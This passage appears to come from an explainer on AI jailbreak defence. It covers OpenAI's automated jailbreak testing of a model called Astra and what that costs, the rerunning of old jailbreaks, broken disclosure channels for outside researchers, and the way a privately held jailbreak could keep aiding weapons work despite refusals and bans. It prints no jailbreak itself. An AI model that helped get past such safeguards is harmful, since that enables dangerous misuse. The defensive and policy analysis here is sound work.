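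A developer can also look for jailbreaks before attackers use them. One part of OpenAI's automated testing of Astra took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $400,000, or less than half a day's serving costs for the example service. OpenAI also reruns old jailbreaks against new models so that updates don't bring back weaknesses OpenAI had fixed.

Outside researchers find other jailbreaks, but they can have trouble reporting them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* says developers often provide no clear way to reach the right team, and its authors had to go through personal contacts. Publishing a powerful jailbreak would get the developer's attention, but it would also let everyone else use the jailbreak before a patch was ready.

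A developer may never detect a jailbreak that an attacker keeps private and uses sparingly. Even a one-day patch is too late if the attacker can ask all 50 questions in an afternoon. OpenAI expects someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon to need repeated help as problems arise, and relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to create friction. If that is right, the attacker has to keep finding new jailbreaks for as long as the laboratory work lasts.
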